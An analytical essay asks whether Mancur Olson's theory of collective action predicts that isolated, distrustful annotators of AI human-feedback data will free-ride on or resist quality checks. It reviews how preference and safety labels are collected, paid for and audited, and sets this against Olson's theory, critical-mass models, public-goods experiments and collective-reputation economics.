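# Does Olson's theory of collective action predict that isolated, distrustful annotators will resist quality control of human feedback?

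## How human feedback is collected, paid for and checked

Human feedback consists of people's judgements about the output of AI models, or about text the models may process, which developers use to train and test the models. The people who make these judgements, usually for pay, are called annotators. A preference label records which of two model answers an annotator judges to be better. A safety label records whether an annotator judges a text or a model's answer to be harmful or to break a rule. Developers buy both kinds of label in large numbers because many qualities of an answer can't be tested automatically. For example, a developer can run a piece of code to see whether it works, but has no comparable test for whether a story is engaging.

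The buyer seldom sees the annotators at work, so it has to check what they deliver. One conjecture, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action, is that annotators who work alone and distrust one another will free-ride on these checks or resist them, making the feedback unreliable. How plausible this is depends a good deal on how the work is organised.

### From the annotator's screen to the model

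*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly every step in producing a preference label. The researchers, who work at the chipmaker Nvidia, took prompts that real users had typed to chatbots and collected two answers to each from different language models. The annotator sees the prompt and both answers, and flags and skips unsuitable tasks, such as those that contain personal data or ask for medical advice. Otherwise the annotator rates each answer on five scales, such as correctness and clarity, and then compares the two on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero option. The annotator also explains the choice in ten to fifty words. Annotators may use a search engine but not a language model.

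Three to five annotators score each pair independently. The final score is the rounded average of the three scores closest together, but the pair is discarded if those three differ by more than two points. If four annotators give −2, −2, −1 and +3, for example, the +3 is dropped, the other three average −1.67, and the pair enters the data set as −2, a score that doesn't show that anyone disagreed.

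A reward model turns thousands of such labels into a general scoring rule. It is a language model with an extra layer that gives a single number, r, for any prompt and answer, and training adjusts it until the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher number. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

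Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The developer then has a second model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and trains the second model to write answers that score well. Wang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Its score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

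A safety label can train a model without a reward model in between. In *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), six university students read borderline prompts, wrote one sentence on what the user wanted, and graded each prompt as completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful or completely harmful. One prompt asked for an insult for someone with a hairy back. The annotator described the intent as getting ways to insult someone and marked the prompt completely harmful. The median label took 57 seconds. The researchers then merged the four grades into safe and harmful, which removed the annotators' doubt because "uncertain harmful" and "completely harmful" became the same label. They used the merged labels to train safety classifiers, which are models that screen what users send to a chatbot. In the simplest training method, the classifier learns to reproduce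 the label directly.

### Buyers, suppliers and pay

Developers usually work with annotators through a supplier. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), an investigation by the Dutch non-profit SOMO, found at least 30 suppliers for five buyers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon alone used 18 of them, according to Dias's *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (2026). Specialist work has its own brokers, including Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, which recruit programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists for firms such as OpenAI and Meta (bianet, *Humans in the machine*, 2026).

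Annotation workforces differ greatly in size and permanence. Scale AI and Translated, the two suppliers for HelpSteer3-Preference, used more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. The safety labels in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) came from a data company's core of 20 to 30 long-term annotators. Contact among annotators varies too. Dias found that workers often do not know the final client and must sign secrecy agreements. Dias also found a page of terms from the supplier Appen that forbids workers to discuss confidential information in outside groups. Scale AI, however, runs moderated discussion channels for its annotators.

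Some suppliers pay by the task. AFP (2025) interviewed a Venezuelan in Medellín who works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. Others combine a piece rate with a quota. Dias describes Brazilians who classified posts for Meta through Appen at about ten cents each. They had to finish 40 posts an hour, or one every 90 seconds, and received $3.50 for each hour they completed successfully. In many cases they received nothing, and under this pressure workers often used ChatGPT to classify the posts.

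Expert work more often carries an hourly rate. On 4 December 2026, the job board AITraining.jobs found platforms advertising $24 to $300 an hour to US residents for work in law, medicine and finance (*The AI Training Rate Card*). Advertised rates overstate earnings when part of the time is unpaid. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the US union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unpaid training and waiting for work among the conditions of US data workers.

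A buyer can also tie pay to quality. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a contract that gives every annotator a base sum and a bonus to those who pass a test of their answers. In a variant called agreement payment, an annotator's pay depends on matching other annotators' answers.

The heaviest sanction is removal from a project. Several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts reportedly lost their jobs for using AI tools (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI*, 2026). Work can also end for reasons unrelated to the annotator. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who train AI, describes a Mercor worker, given the pseudonym Katya, who joined a channel where several hundred people were writing prompts and model answers. The project stopped two days after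 she began, and a supervisor announced its cancellation some days later.

### Five kinds of check

A gold question is an item with a known answer, mixed into the work to test the annotator. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model on judgements of video clips, made 5 per cent of the pairs hidden tests and discarded all data from any annotator who failed them. Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two requirements for a good gold question: its answer must be nearly certain, and it must look like the rest of the work. If annotators can recognise a test, it measures only how they behave when they know they are being checked.

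In an expert audit, a manager or senior annotator inspects a sample of one person's labels. This is the usual method in industry, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculate that it is expensive for preference labels. On three of four public data sets, an auditor would have to check some 100 to 500 items per annotator to tell careful from careless work with tolerable error, even on optimistic assumptions. That is hardly practical for an annotator who labels 1,000 items a week, and a company that could afford it could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

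The same authors prefer a self-consistency check, which shows the annotator the same item twice and compares the two answers. Let η be the share of items that the annotator treats with care, and let δ stand for the wavering that remains even then. The two answers match with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

With δ at 0.1, a fully careful annotator matches 95 per cent of the time, one who guesses on half the items 72.5 per cent, and one who always guesses 50 per cent. The formula assumes that careless annotators click at random. An annotator who always picks the left-hand answer would match every time, unless the buyer swaps the order of the answers on the second showing.

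Consensus labelling gives one item to several annotators and combines their answers. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, tested whether labels made by software agreed with human judgement. They split six annotators into two panels of three, gave each panel 75 pairs of recorded conversations between an AI agent and a user, and took the majority vote as the human answer. In peer review, the fifth check, one annotator assesses another's work to accept, correct or grade it. For *IF-RewardBench* (2026), two annotators independently verified each preference, and only pairs that both found correct and unambiguous stayed in the data. The annotators also checked the judgements from the previous stage and corrected errors.

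Gold questions compare an annotator's label with a known answer, audits compare it with a superior's judgment, and self-consistency checks compare it with the annotator's own earlier choice. Consensus labelling and peer review involve other annotators, so what happens to one person's label depends partly on what colleagues do.

Current projects often combine several checks. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had to establish whether AI agents that operate a computer had completed their tasks. Annotators wrote about 1,500 task instructions, and about 800 remained after colleagues screened them for ambiguity. Three annotators then independently judged each recording of an agent at work. A unanimous verdict was final. When the three disagreed, two senior reviewers studied the recording together and decided by discussion rather than by counting votes. This produced 1,019 labelled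 recordings and took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes of human time for each recording kept. Most of the 284 recordings in the harder test set were ones on which the three annotators had disagreed. The team used no new human annotation for the separate set of about 100,000 judgements on which it trained its own reward models.

### Reliability, correctness and honest disagreement

Reliability is the extent to which labels would stay the same if careful annotators repeated the work. Reliable labels can still be wrong, for example if every annotator follows the same flawed guideline or mistakes a confident tone for accuracy. Ferrao and colleagues found that their annotators' labels matched the original labels for the same prompts in only about 72 per cent of cases. When two sets of labels differ, at least one contains errors by any single standard, but the disagreement alone doesn't show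 which.

Agreement figures also depend on whether they are measured before or after the data is filtered. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. HelpSteer3-Preference has a very high weighted kappa of 0.89, which the paper attributes partly to removing outlying scores and pairs with large disagreement. The figure is therefore a better measure of agreement among the labels that were kept than among the annotators' first judgements.

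Low agreement between annotators can come from carelessness or from real differences in preference. Liu, Wang and colleagues separate the two in a simple model. Careless annotators choose each answer with probability one half. Careful annotators choose answer 1 with probability p, the share of the population that really prefers it. If p is 0.9, two careful annotators agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If p is 0.6, they agree only 52 per cent of the time, while two careless annotators agree 50 per cent of the time. On close questions, therefore, comparing annotators' answers hardly helps to distinguish careful annotators from careless ones.

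It is often unclear which of two outputs is better. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15 per cent of its samples because its annotators, a small group of PhD students, reached no consensus on the better output. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 350 pieces of creative writing to three annotators each and kept the 207 on which they agreed. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on close to 80 per cent of preference pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) concludes that some preferences are ill-defined or not universal, even with a structured protocol.

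Annotators also disagree about borderline safety judgements. The students who labelled borderline prompts for Ferrao and colleagues had training in language processing, written guidelines and a shared pilot round, but their kappa on the safe-or-harmful decision was only 0.55. Most of their disagreements were between neighbouring grades, which looks more like honest doubt than random clicking. A buyer who penalises annotators whenever they disagree with the majority will therefore penalise some careful ones.

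### The conjecture as an argument

The conjecture needs a few more terms. A common good is a benefit that no member of a group can be kept from enjoying, whether or not they helped to provide it. Free-riding means enjoying such a good while leaving its cost to others. It differs from shirking, which is giving less effort than one is paid for because the payer cannot see it, and which a single worker can do with no group at all. An isolated annotator works without contact with others who do the same work. Peer distrust is the expectation that other annotators will be careless, dishonest or unfair. Resistance is action against a check. It may be individual, as when someone avoids a task or leaves, or collective, as in an organised refusal. With these terms, the argument has five premises:

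1. Reliable feedback is a common good of the annotators.
2. Each annotator therefore leaves the cost of providing it to the others.
3. Isolation removes the pressure from colleagues that would otherwise correct this.
4. Distrust of their peers makes annotators oppose checks on quality.
5. Annotators can act on that opposition enough to spoil the feedback.

The conclusion is that feedback from isolated, distrustful annotators will be unreliable even where the buyer tries to control its quality. The first three premises are meant to explain why annotators would take too little care, and the last two why the checks would fail to detect this. Either half could be true without the other. Annotators might free-ride but be unable to stop a gold question from exposing them, or they might oppose a check for reasons unrelated to a common good.

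## What Olson's theory says and when it applies

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that a group whose members share an interest won't necessarily act on it, contrary to what people often assume. All the members of a large group may want the same thing and agree on how to get it, yet still not get it, because each of them does better by letting the others contribute.

Olson's argument starts with a competitive market. Every grower of a crop gains from a higher price, and together the growers could raise it by producing less. But a grower who cuts back alone loses sales without noticeably raising the price. It also doesn't pay a grower to help fund a lobbyist who might win the industry a tariff, since the tariff would protect growers who paid nothing. Olson tests the idea on the state. No major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions,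 even though citizens feel loyal to their countries and depend on law and order.

A price, a tariff and public order are all common goods, or "collective goods" in Olson's term. Whether a good is common depends on the group. A parade is a common good for people whose windows overlook the route, but a private good for people who must buy a seat in the stands to see it.

### When it pays to contribute

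In Olson's notation, V_g is the value of the good to the whole group, F_i is the fraction of that value which member i receives, and C is the cost of providing the good. The member's own gain, V_i, equals F_i × V_g. Providing the good leaves the member better off if V_i > C, which is the same as

F_i > C/V_g.

The condition describes a member who would bear the whole cost alone, and meeting it creates only a presumption that the group will get the good. The condition also applies to a single contribution if V_g is the value that contribution adds for the group and C is its cost.

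Suppose that a contribution costs a member $20 and adds $100 to the group's gain, which the members share equally. C/V_g is 0.2. In a group of 4, F_i is 0.25, so a contributor gets back $25 and comes out $5 ahead. In a group of 1,000, F_i is 0.001. A member who contributed would get back 10 cents and lose $19.90, so the member does not contribute. Yet if all 1,000 members paid their $20, each would receive $100.

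How much a willing member provides is a separate matter. If T is the amount of the good, the member stops where

F_i × (dV_g/dT) = dC/dT,

that is, where the member's share of the next unit's value equals the cost of that unit. If a second contribution in the group of 4 costs another 20 dollars but adds only 70, the contributor's share is $17.50, and nobody makes it, although the group as a whole would gain 50 dollars. Small groups therefore tend to get some of the good but less than would suit them.

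Some members of a group may gain more than others. The owner of a large estate gains more from a cut in property tax than the owner of a cottage, and so has more reason to campaign for one. Once the estate owner has won the cut, the cottage owner benefits without having campaigned. Similarly, if one of the 1,000 members received 30 per cent of the gain, that member would get back 30 dollars and so would contribute.

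Olson's argument assumes only that people choose effective means to their ends, whether or not those ends are selfish. A farmer who cared only about other farmers would still see that cutting production alone helps none of them noticeably, and would find a better use for the sacrifice. Olson compares cutting back alone to trying to hold back a flood with a pail.

### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

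Olson sorts groups by how much one member's action matters. In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough to provide the good alone, as in the group of 4. An intermediate group has no such member but is small enough for people to notice who contributes. Suppose eight people share the $100. A member who pays $20 gets back only $12.50 from that contribution, so nobody would act alone. But whenever one member stops paying, each of the others loses $12.50 and may stop too. A member who foresees this may or may not keep paying, and the theory does not predict which.

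In a latent group, such as the 1,000, nobody notices whether any one member contributes, so nobody reacts. The theory firmly predicts only for latent groups that they will go without the good unless something else gets members to contribute. A group's type depends mainly on its size, but also on information, so a group can make its members more noticeable to one another by publishing who has contributed. Larger groups are also harder to organise, because more people have to find one another, bargain over how to share the burden and keep an organisation running.

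### Selective incentives and trade unions

A latent group needs a selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether a person contributed. In the group of 1,000, any fine above $19.90 for not contributing is enough. Rewards also work. Olson (2008) points out in *collective action*, an economics dictionary entry, that associations of doctors and lawyers offer their members journals, certification and insurance. The unemployed have nothing comparable, because they can't make membership of an organisation a condition of having a job and don't gather at a workplace they could picket.

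Trade unions are the most detailed case in the 1965 book. A union wins higher wages for every worker it represents, including those who never joined. A strike costs each striker a full income, while anyone who keeps working earns at least the usual wage. Olson argues that large unions survive these incentives mainly through compulsion. The New York shoemakers' constitution of 1805, for example, forbade members to work for anyone who employed a non-member. A few unions relied more on benefits reserved for members. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers, founded in Britain in 1851, paid sickness, unemployment and retirement benefits. By the time of the book, roughly 95 per cent of unionised American workers were covered by arrangements that generally made membership very hard to avoid.

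Compulsion can't explain how unions begin, since workers have to organise before they can compel anyone. Olson argues that the first unions formed in small workplaces and used compulsion later, to grow. Enforcement also takes effort, which members may leave to others, a problem called second-order free-riding. The historical evidence for the theory is suggestive at best. Union membership rose along with strikes for union recognition, but the growth in membership could have caused some of the strikes.

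The respect of friends is also a selective incentive, because people can give it to those who help and withhold it from those who don't. Olson thought it works mainly in groups small enough for face-to-face contact. In a very large group, one person's failure to contribute changes nothing, so others have little reason to snub anyone for it, and the disapproval of strangers matters little to someone whose friends are elsewhere. Farmers, for example, usually give the highest status to the neighbour who grows the most, even though he does the most to lower the price. Large groups can use social pressure only if they are made up of small ones, as a national union is made up of local branches.

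This weakens the conjecture's third premise, that isolation removes the pressure that would otherwise correct free-riding. HelpSteer3-Preference had at least 6,400 annotators, most of whom could never have known one another, so isolation removed little pressure unless they would otherwise have worked in small teams. Isolation would matter more for a core of 20 or 30 long-term annotators.

### Free-riding without opposition

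Olson's theory gives free-riders no reason to obstruct the common good, and they often support rules that would force them to contribute. Olson cites a survey of a district of the American machinists' union, where attendance at meetings had dropped after the union stopped fining absentees. Only 29 per cent of the members were satisfied with the attendance. The researchers found the members inconsistent, since they could have solved the problem by turning up. Olson considered them rational, because each member benefited from a full meeting but had to give up an evening to attend.

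Votes on compulsory membership show the same pattern on a larger scale. After the Second World War, US law required a secret ballot before a union could make membership compulsory. In the first four months, unions won all but four of 664 ballots, with more than 90 per cent of the employees in favour. Congress dropped the requirement in 1951, after unions had won 97 per cent of the ballots over four years. Unions had to petition for these ballots and presumably did so where they expected to win, so the figures are less representative.

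Olson's theory therefore doesn't support the conjecture's fourth premise, that annotators oppose checks on quality. An annotator who takes little care might welcome gold questions for everyone, for the same reason as the machinists. Annotators may dislike a check because it takes unpaid time or rejects good work, but that is a private motive, which we can explain without a theory of groups. And if annotators as a group would gain from defeating a check, its defeat would itself be a common good, so most of them would have reason to leave the campaign to others.

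### Does a larger group do worse?

In the worked example, the total gain stays at 100 dollars however many people share it, so each share shrinks as the group grows. But many goods have what economists call jointness of supply. A bridge, for example, costs the same whether ten people or a thousand cross it, and each of them gets the full use of it. If a 20-dollar contribution gives every member 25 dollars regardless of group size, a contributor in a group of 1,000 is still 5 dollars ahead and so still contributes.

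John Chamberlin formalized this point in a 1974 model in which the total supply of such a good rises with group size even though each member gives less. Russell Hardin discussed it at length in 1982. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, conclude that Olson's claim about size clearly holds only when the cost of the good rises in proportion to the number who share it. Their example is a university department that needs one shared computer terminal for every two members. A 500-dollar terminal meets a fifth of the need in a department of 10 but only a fiftieth in a department of 100, so buying one improves each colleague's access far less in the larger department.

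With full jointness the effect of size reverses, because a larger group is more likely to include someone willing to pay. Suppose that one computer user in a hundred has both the money and the motive to connect a whole installation to an international network. The chance that at least one of n users will do so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 10 per cent for 10 users, just over 60 per cent for 100, and nearly 100 per cent for 1,000.

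Oliver and Marwell call the people who provide the good a critical mass, and show that a larger group may need fewer of them. For example, if a software package costs 125 dollars and every user is willing to give 5 dollars, it takes 25 users to pay for it. If the amounts instead vary around an average of 5 dollars, with a standard deviation of one dollar, the most generous 20 users are enough in a group of 100, 17 in a group of 1,000 and 16 in a group of 10,000, because a larger group contains more unusually generous people.

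The calculation assumes that people are willing to give fixed sums and ignores how they coordinate, so it can't show why a self-interested user would give anything. The network example is less open to this objection because the user who pays gains more than the connection costs. In Olson's terms, that makes the installation a privileged group, however large it is. He considered large groups of this kind in a footnote and called them "surely empirically trivial". He argued that most things large groups want cost far more than any one member would gain. A member who did provide the good would buy only enough for private purposes, so the group would fall further short of what it needed as it grew.

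The second reply is compatible with Chamberlin's result, since total supply and the shortfall can both increase. The first is an empirical claim, on which the two sides are closer than they seem. Oliver and Marwell accept that a group of any size fails if the good costs more than its most interested members can or will pay. They attribute the problem to the cost of the good, while Olson attributes it to the number of people who share it, but in a particular case both would look at what a contribution costs and what the most interested member gets back from it.

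A critical mass can also draw other people in. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira distinguish two patterns in *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I*. In one, a few people provide the good while the rest do nothing, which is most likely when each contribution adds less than the one before. In the other, a few people contribute enough to get the effort started, which makes it worthwhile for many others to join.

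### An experiment with groups of up to 100

In a laboratory, experimenters can vary group size and each member's return separately, which is rarely possible elsewhere. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) found that larger groups did worse when each member's return from a contribution fell as the group grew, but its groups had only 4 or 10 members. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) extended the design to groups of 40 and 100, in 87 experiments with 1,908 economics students.

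In each of ten rounds, every student divided 50 tokens between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account paid its owner 1 cent, while a token in the group account paid every member, including the giver, a fixed fraction of a cent. If that fraction was 0.30, a token given in a group of 100 earned the group 30 cents in total but cost its giver a net 0.70 cents. So each student earned the most in every round by giving nothing, but the group earned the most if everyone gave everything. In most of the experiments, the rounds were days apart and students earned course credit instead of money.

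At a return of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 gave more than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75, size made no discernible difference. These results contradict the belief that increasing group size by itself reduces contributions. They don't test Olson's main mechanism, though, because each member's return stayed the same as the group grew. Some other pairs of designs come closer to testing it, because a token produced the same total in both but more people shared that total in one.

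| Total produced by one token | Smaller group | Larger group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 cents | 4 members, 0.30 cents each | 40 members, 0.03 cents each | Low giving in both |
| 3 cents | 4 members, 0.75 cents each | 10 members, 0.30 cents each | The smaller group gave more |
| 30 cents | 40 members, 0.75 cents each | 100 members, 0.30 cents each | No discernible difference |

Only the middle pair shows the fall we would expect from Olson's argument. Strictly, the theory predicts no giving in any of these designs, but participants gave some tokens in every one. In the later rounds, groups of 100 still gave 30 to 40 per cent of their tokens. By the tenth round, 37 to 39 per cent of their members gave nothing and 15 to 20 per cent gave everything.

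The free-riding figures include some absences, because a student who missed a round was counted as giving nothing. In groups of 100, students missed at least 35 per cent of the decisions in the later rounds. Course credit doesn't seem to explain why students contributed so much, since Isaac and colleagues observed even higher contributions in three experiments with 40 people and cash payments.

### Where trust comes in

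In a latent group, a member's opinion of the others doesn't change which choice leaves that member better off. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, if nobody else contributes, a member who pays $20 gets back 10 cents and loses $19.90. If all 999 others contribute, the member ends up with $99.90 by abstaining and $80 by paying, which is again a difference of $19.90. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the general argument that if the supply is inadequate, one person's payment won't make it adequate, and if it is adequate, that person can have it without paying. A trusting member and a suspicious one should therefore behave alike. Expectations do matter in an intermediate group, specifically expectations about whether the others would react if a member stopped paying.

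Trust matters more in versions of the theory with a threshold. Suppose that each of the 1,000 members receives 100 dollars if at least 600 contribute, and nothing otherwise. A contribution of 20 dollars then makes a difference only if exactly 599 others contribute, so it is worth making only if the chance of that exceeds one in five. A member who expects too few others to contribute will keep the money, but so will one who is confident that enough others will, so more trust doesn't always lead to more contributions.

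Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist known for work on shared resources, proposes a different amendment, which concerns what people want. She recalls that Olson's claim about self-interested people became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Her alternative includes conditional cooperators, who are willing to contribute as long as they expect enough others to do the same. Suppose that of ten people, three always contribute, three never do, and four contribute if they expect at least half of the other nine to. If the four trust one another, each expects six of the other nine to contribute, and seven people do. If they don't, each counts on only the three who always contribute, so none of the four contributes, even though the people and the payoffs are the same.

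Olson could have counted guilt as a selective incentive, since it affects only people who fail to do their part. He declined to use moral motives as an explanation, because nobody can establish what moved a particular person and the theory might become impossible to test. That concern is fair, but such motives could still explain some of the giving seen in experiments. In two 40-round games that Isaac and colleagues ran with groups of ten, giving fell from 57.5 per cent of the tokens to 6.8 per cent. In a 60-round game it fell more slowly, from 51 to 19.2 per cent. Giving would decline like this if conditional cooperators gave less as they noticed free-riders around them. Isaac and colleagues suggest instead that players give partly to encourage others to give later, which would explain why giving lasted longer when more rounds remained. Under both explanations, what people expect of others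 affects how much they give.

Peer distrust can thus reduce contributions, but only given assumptions that Olson's 1965 theory does not contain. This does not show that distrust also turns people against checks, since someone who suspects colleagues of carelessness may want more checking.

### Conditions for applying the theory

The prediction that a group will fail to provide a good for itself depends on five conditions:

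1. **A shared benefit.** The members of an identifiable group all gain from the same thing. If the gain goes to somebody else, a person who does not help to produce it is not free-riding.
2. **No exclusion.** Nobody can feasibly keep non-contributors from enjoying the benefit. Otherwise the group could simply charge for it.
3. **A private cost.** Contributors give up time, money or effort of their own, and the others don't repay them.
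4. **A negligible individual effect.** A contributor's share of what the contribution adds is smaller than its cost, and no other member notices whether that person contributes. If the share is larger, the group is privileged. If the others notice, it is intermediate, and the outcome is uncertain.
5. **No selective incentive.** Nobody rewards or penalises members individually according to whether they contribute. A wage, bonus or threat of dismissal can remove the reason to free-ride, to the extent that whoever applies it can tell who has contributed.

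## Whether annotators share a common good

The conjecture's first premise is that reliable feedback is a common good for the annotators. Paid annotators don't keep the labels they produce, so the premise holds only if careful labelling brings them some other shared benefit. The possible benefits are a safer model, a good reputation with buyers, the acceptance of a batch that several people worked on, and fair pay and rules.

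### The data set and the model

The company that pays for an accurate data set owns it and decides who may use it. Such data often stays proprietary, as Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues point out in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023). If an annotator clicks at random, the buyer gets worse data but the other annotators lose nothing, so the careless annotator is shirking rather than free-riding on colleagues.

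A safer model benefits annotators along with everybody else. If a chatbot refuses to help someone build a weapon, nobody can reserve that protection for the people who labelled its training data. But the whole public shares the benefit, so each person's share is tiny. Suppose that one careful safety label prevents $1,000 worth of harm, spread evenly over a billion people. The annotator's share is a ten-thousandth of a cent. Even if the label prevented $1 million worth of harm, the annotator's share would be only a tenth of a cent.

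Olson's theory does predict that this benefit won't make a self-interested annotator careful. It predicts the same for annotators who share an office and trust one another fully, so isolation and distrust don't change the prediction. An annotator who cared about the public's gain as much as their own would weigh the effort against the whole $1,000, and might well be careful. But they would also have to believe that one label makes a difference, which is doubtful in a project like HelpSteer3-Preference, where several people score each item and outlying scores are dropped.

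### Data sets made by volunteers

The premise fits much better when the data set is open to everyone, because people who did none of the work can then benefit from it. OpenAssistant Conversations, released in 2023, contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, nearly all written by volunteers. More than 13,500 people completed over 625,000 tasks, an average of about 46 each, but Kilcher and colleagues report that a small number of "power users" contributed a significant share of the data.

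The volunteers wrote prompts, answered them in the role of an AI assistant, and judged one another's messages. When several people flagged a message as spam, the platform removed it automatically. Several volunteers also ranked the answers to the same prompt, and the project merged their rankings into one. Contributors earned points that moved them up public leaderboards. They received many of the points for an answer only if other users rated it well, and could lose points if others marked it as spam. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which ranked users by the complaints and negative ratings they had received.

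In Olson's terms, OpenAssistant's points are a selective incentive, though he doubted that status could motivate people much in a large group of strangers. We can't tell from OpenAssistant whether he was right, because the project had no version without points for comparison.

The volunteers may not have needed much of an incentive. In a survey of 270 contributors, 62 per cent found the tasks enjoyable and engaging, and 95 per cent were glad they had taken part, although 41 per cent found the tasks repetitive. The survey went out on the project's chat server, so it probably reached the keenest people. Someone who enjoys the work sacrifices little or nothing by contributing, and so has little reason to leave it to others. The mix of contributions also suggests that it mattered how burdensome a task was. Writing an opening prompt was so popular that the project chose among the prompts by lottery.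 Of its 66,497 conversations, 52,159 never got beyond the first message and only 10,968 were complete.

*Aya Dataset* (2024) documents the unevenness of a later open project in more detail. Volunteers wrote and corrected 204,114 examples of prompts and answers in 65 languages. The project had 2,997 registered users in 119 countries, many of whom contributed only one or two examples. In 12 languages, the five most active people supplied everything, and one person supplied all the Zulu examples and another all the Sindhi.

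Aya's volunteers reviewed the work of others in the same language, and the average rating of a person's examples became their quality score on a public leaderboard. The organisers also sent gifts, such as T-shirts, to committed volunteers. This kind of review needs at least two annotators per language, but the Sindhi data had only one active annotator. Review also did not catch every problem early. One contributor submitted 3,684 examples in three languages without phrasing the prompts as questions or instructions.

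Midway through the project, the organisers introduced the quality score to shift attention from the number of contributions to their quality. Afterwards, the volume of contributions rose and the answers got longer. But the guidelines for the score encouraged longer answers, and length is a poor measure of quality. Across the data, the correlation between an example's length and its approval by reviewers was only 0.27.

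Rewards for volume can do harm as well. For *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) collected 12,890 preference labels from about 1,680 Basque speakers in two weeks, and offered prizes for activity. The prizes increased participation but also attracted dishonest users who rushed through the comparisons to win, and the researchers had to find and ban them. Such prizes are selective incentives for clicking rather than for the honest judgments the project needed. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*, argue more generally that data collection should rely less on external rewards and more on people's own motivation.

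The French government's site compar:IA comes closer to doing that. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and may vote for the better one. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that visitors had cast more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, without pay, rankings or badges. The site does give them free access to 104 models in return. It also reveals which two models wrote the answers only after a visitor has given feedback, which is a small selective incentive. The site has no user accounts, so it is hard to say how unevenly visitors contributed.

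In OpenAssistant and Aya, a few people did much of the work on data sets that anyone may use, and some of the languages Aya set out to cover received too few contributions to be included. Olson would expect both. But these large, scattered groups did produce substantial data sets, which a strict reading of his theory of latent groups doesn't predict. Oliver and Marwell's theory of critical mass describes this better. A data set takes no more work to make if a million people download it, so a few enthusiasts can be enough. The uneven contributions are weak evidence for either theory, however, since they would also arise if people differed only in how much spare time they had.

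In paid work, the buyer doesn't depend on enthusiasts, because it can hire more people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected preferences from 3,603 annotators at rates of $28 to $90 an hour, and no annotator completed more than 249 conversations.

### The workforce's reputation

Paid annotators share an interest in a steady supply of tasks. If a buyer comes to think a supplier's annotators are careless, it can take its next project elsewhere, and the careful annotators lose work too. The economist Jean Tirole analysed this kind of problem in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, a 1993 working paper that he published in revised form in 1996. His model applies whenever outsiders know a group's record better than each member's.

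One version of the model concerns a firm that sells goods of uncertain quality. Buyers can't tell who made a particular item, so they pay according to the firm's past average. If a good item is worth H to them, a bad one is worth L, and they expect a fraction ν of the items to be good, the price is

p = νH + (1 − ν)L.

The workers share the revenue equally. Some are always careful and some never are. The rest are opportunists, for whom a careful item takes extra effort worth G. The firm sometimes discovers that a worker has produced bad items, and then fires that worker.

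Let s be the fraction of future earnings that an opportunist can expect to lose by being careless, with later earnings counting for less than earlier ones. In this simplified notation, it pays an opportunist to be careful if

G < s × p.

Suppose H is $10, L is $2, G is $5 and s is two-thirds. Workers who care only about money then gain from being careful only if the price is above $7.50. In a firm with a good reputation, buyers might expect seven items in eight to be good and so pay $9. Opportunists there are careful, because carelessness would cost them $6 per item on average and save only $5 of effort. In a firm with a bad reputation, buyers might expect only half the items to be good and so pay $6. Carelessness then costs an opportunist only $4 per item on average, which is less than the effort it saves. Two firms that recruit from the same pool of workers can therefore settle into opposite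 habits, each confirming what its buyers expect.

The reputation is a common good because it raises everyone's earnings. But no worker in the model is careful for the sake of the reputation, because one person's bad items barely change the average. The opportunists are careful because they might lose their jobs. Dismissal is a selective incentive, and a good reputation strengthens it by giving each worker more to lose. If the firm couldn't observe individual workers, s would be zero and no opportunist would be careful. The group's reputation wouldn't matter if buyers could observe each worker perfectly.

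Annotation suppliers are somewhere in between. Scale AI kept spreadsheets that marked individual contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. But such records are useful only if they describe the person doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports a black market in European accounts for AI training. Someone who can replace a bought account after being dismissed has less to lose from being careless.

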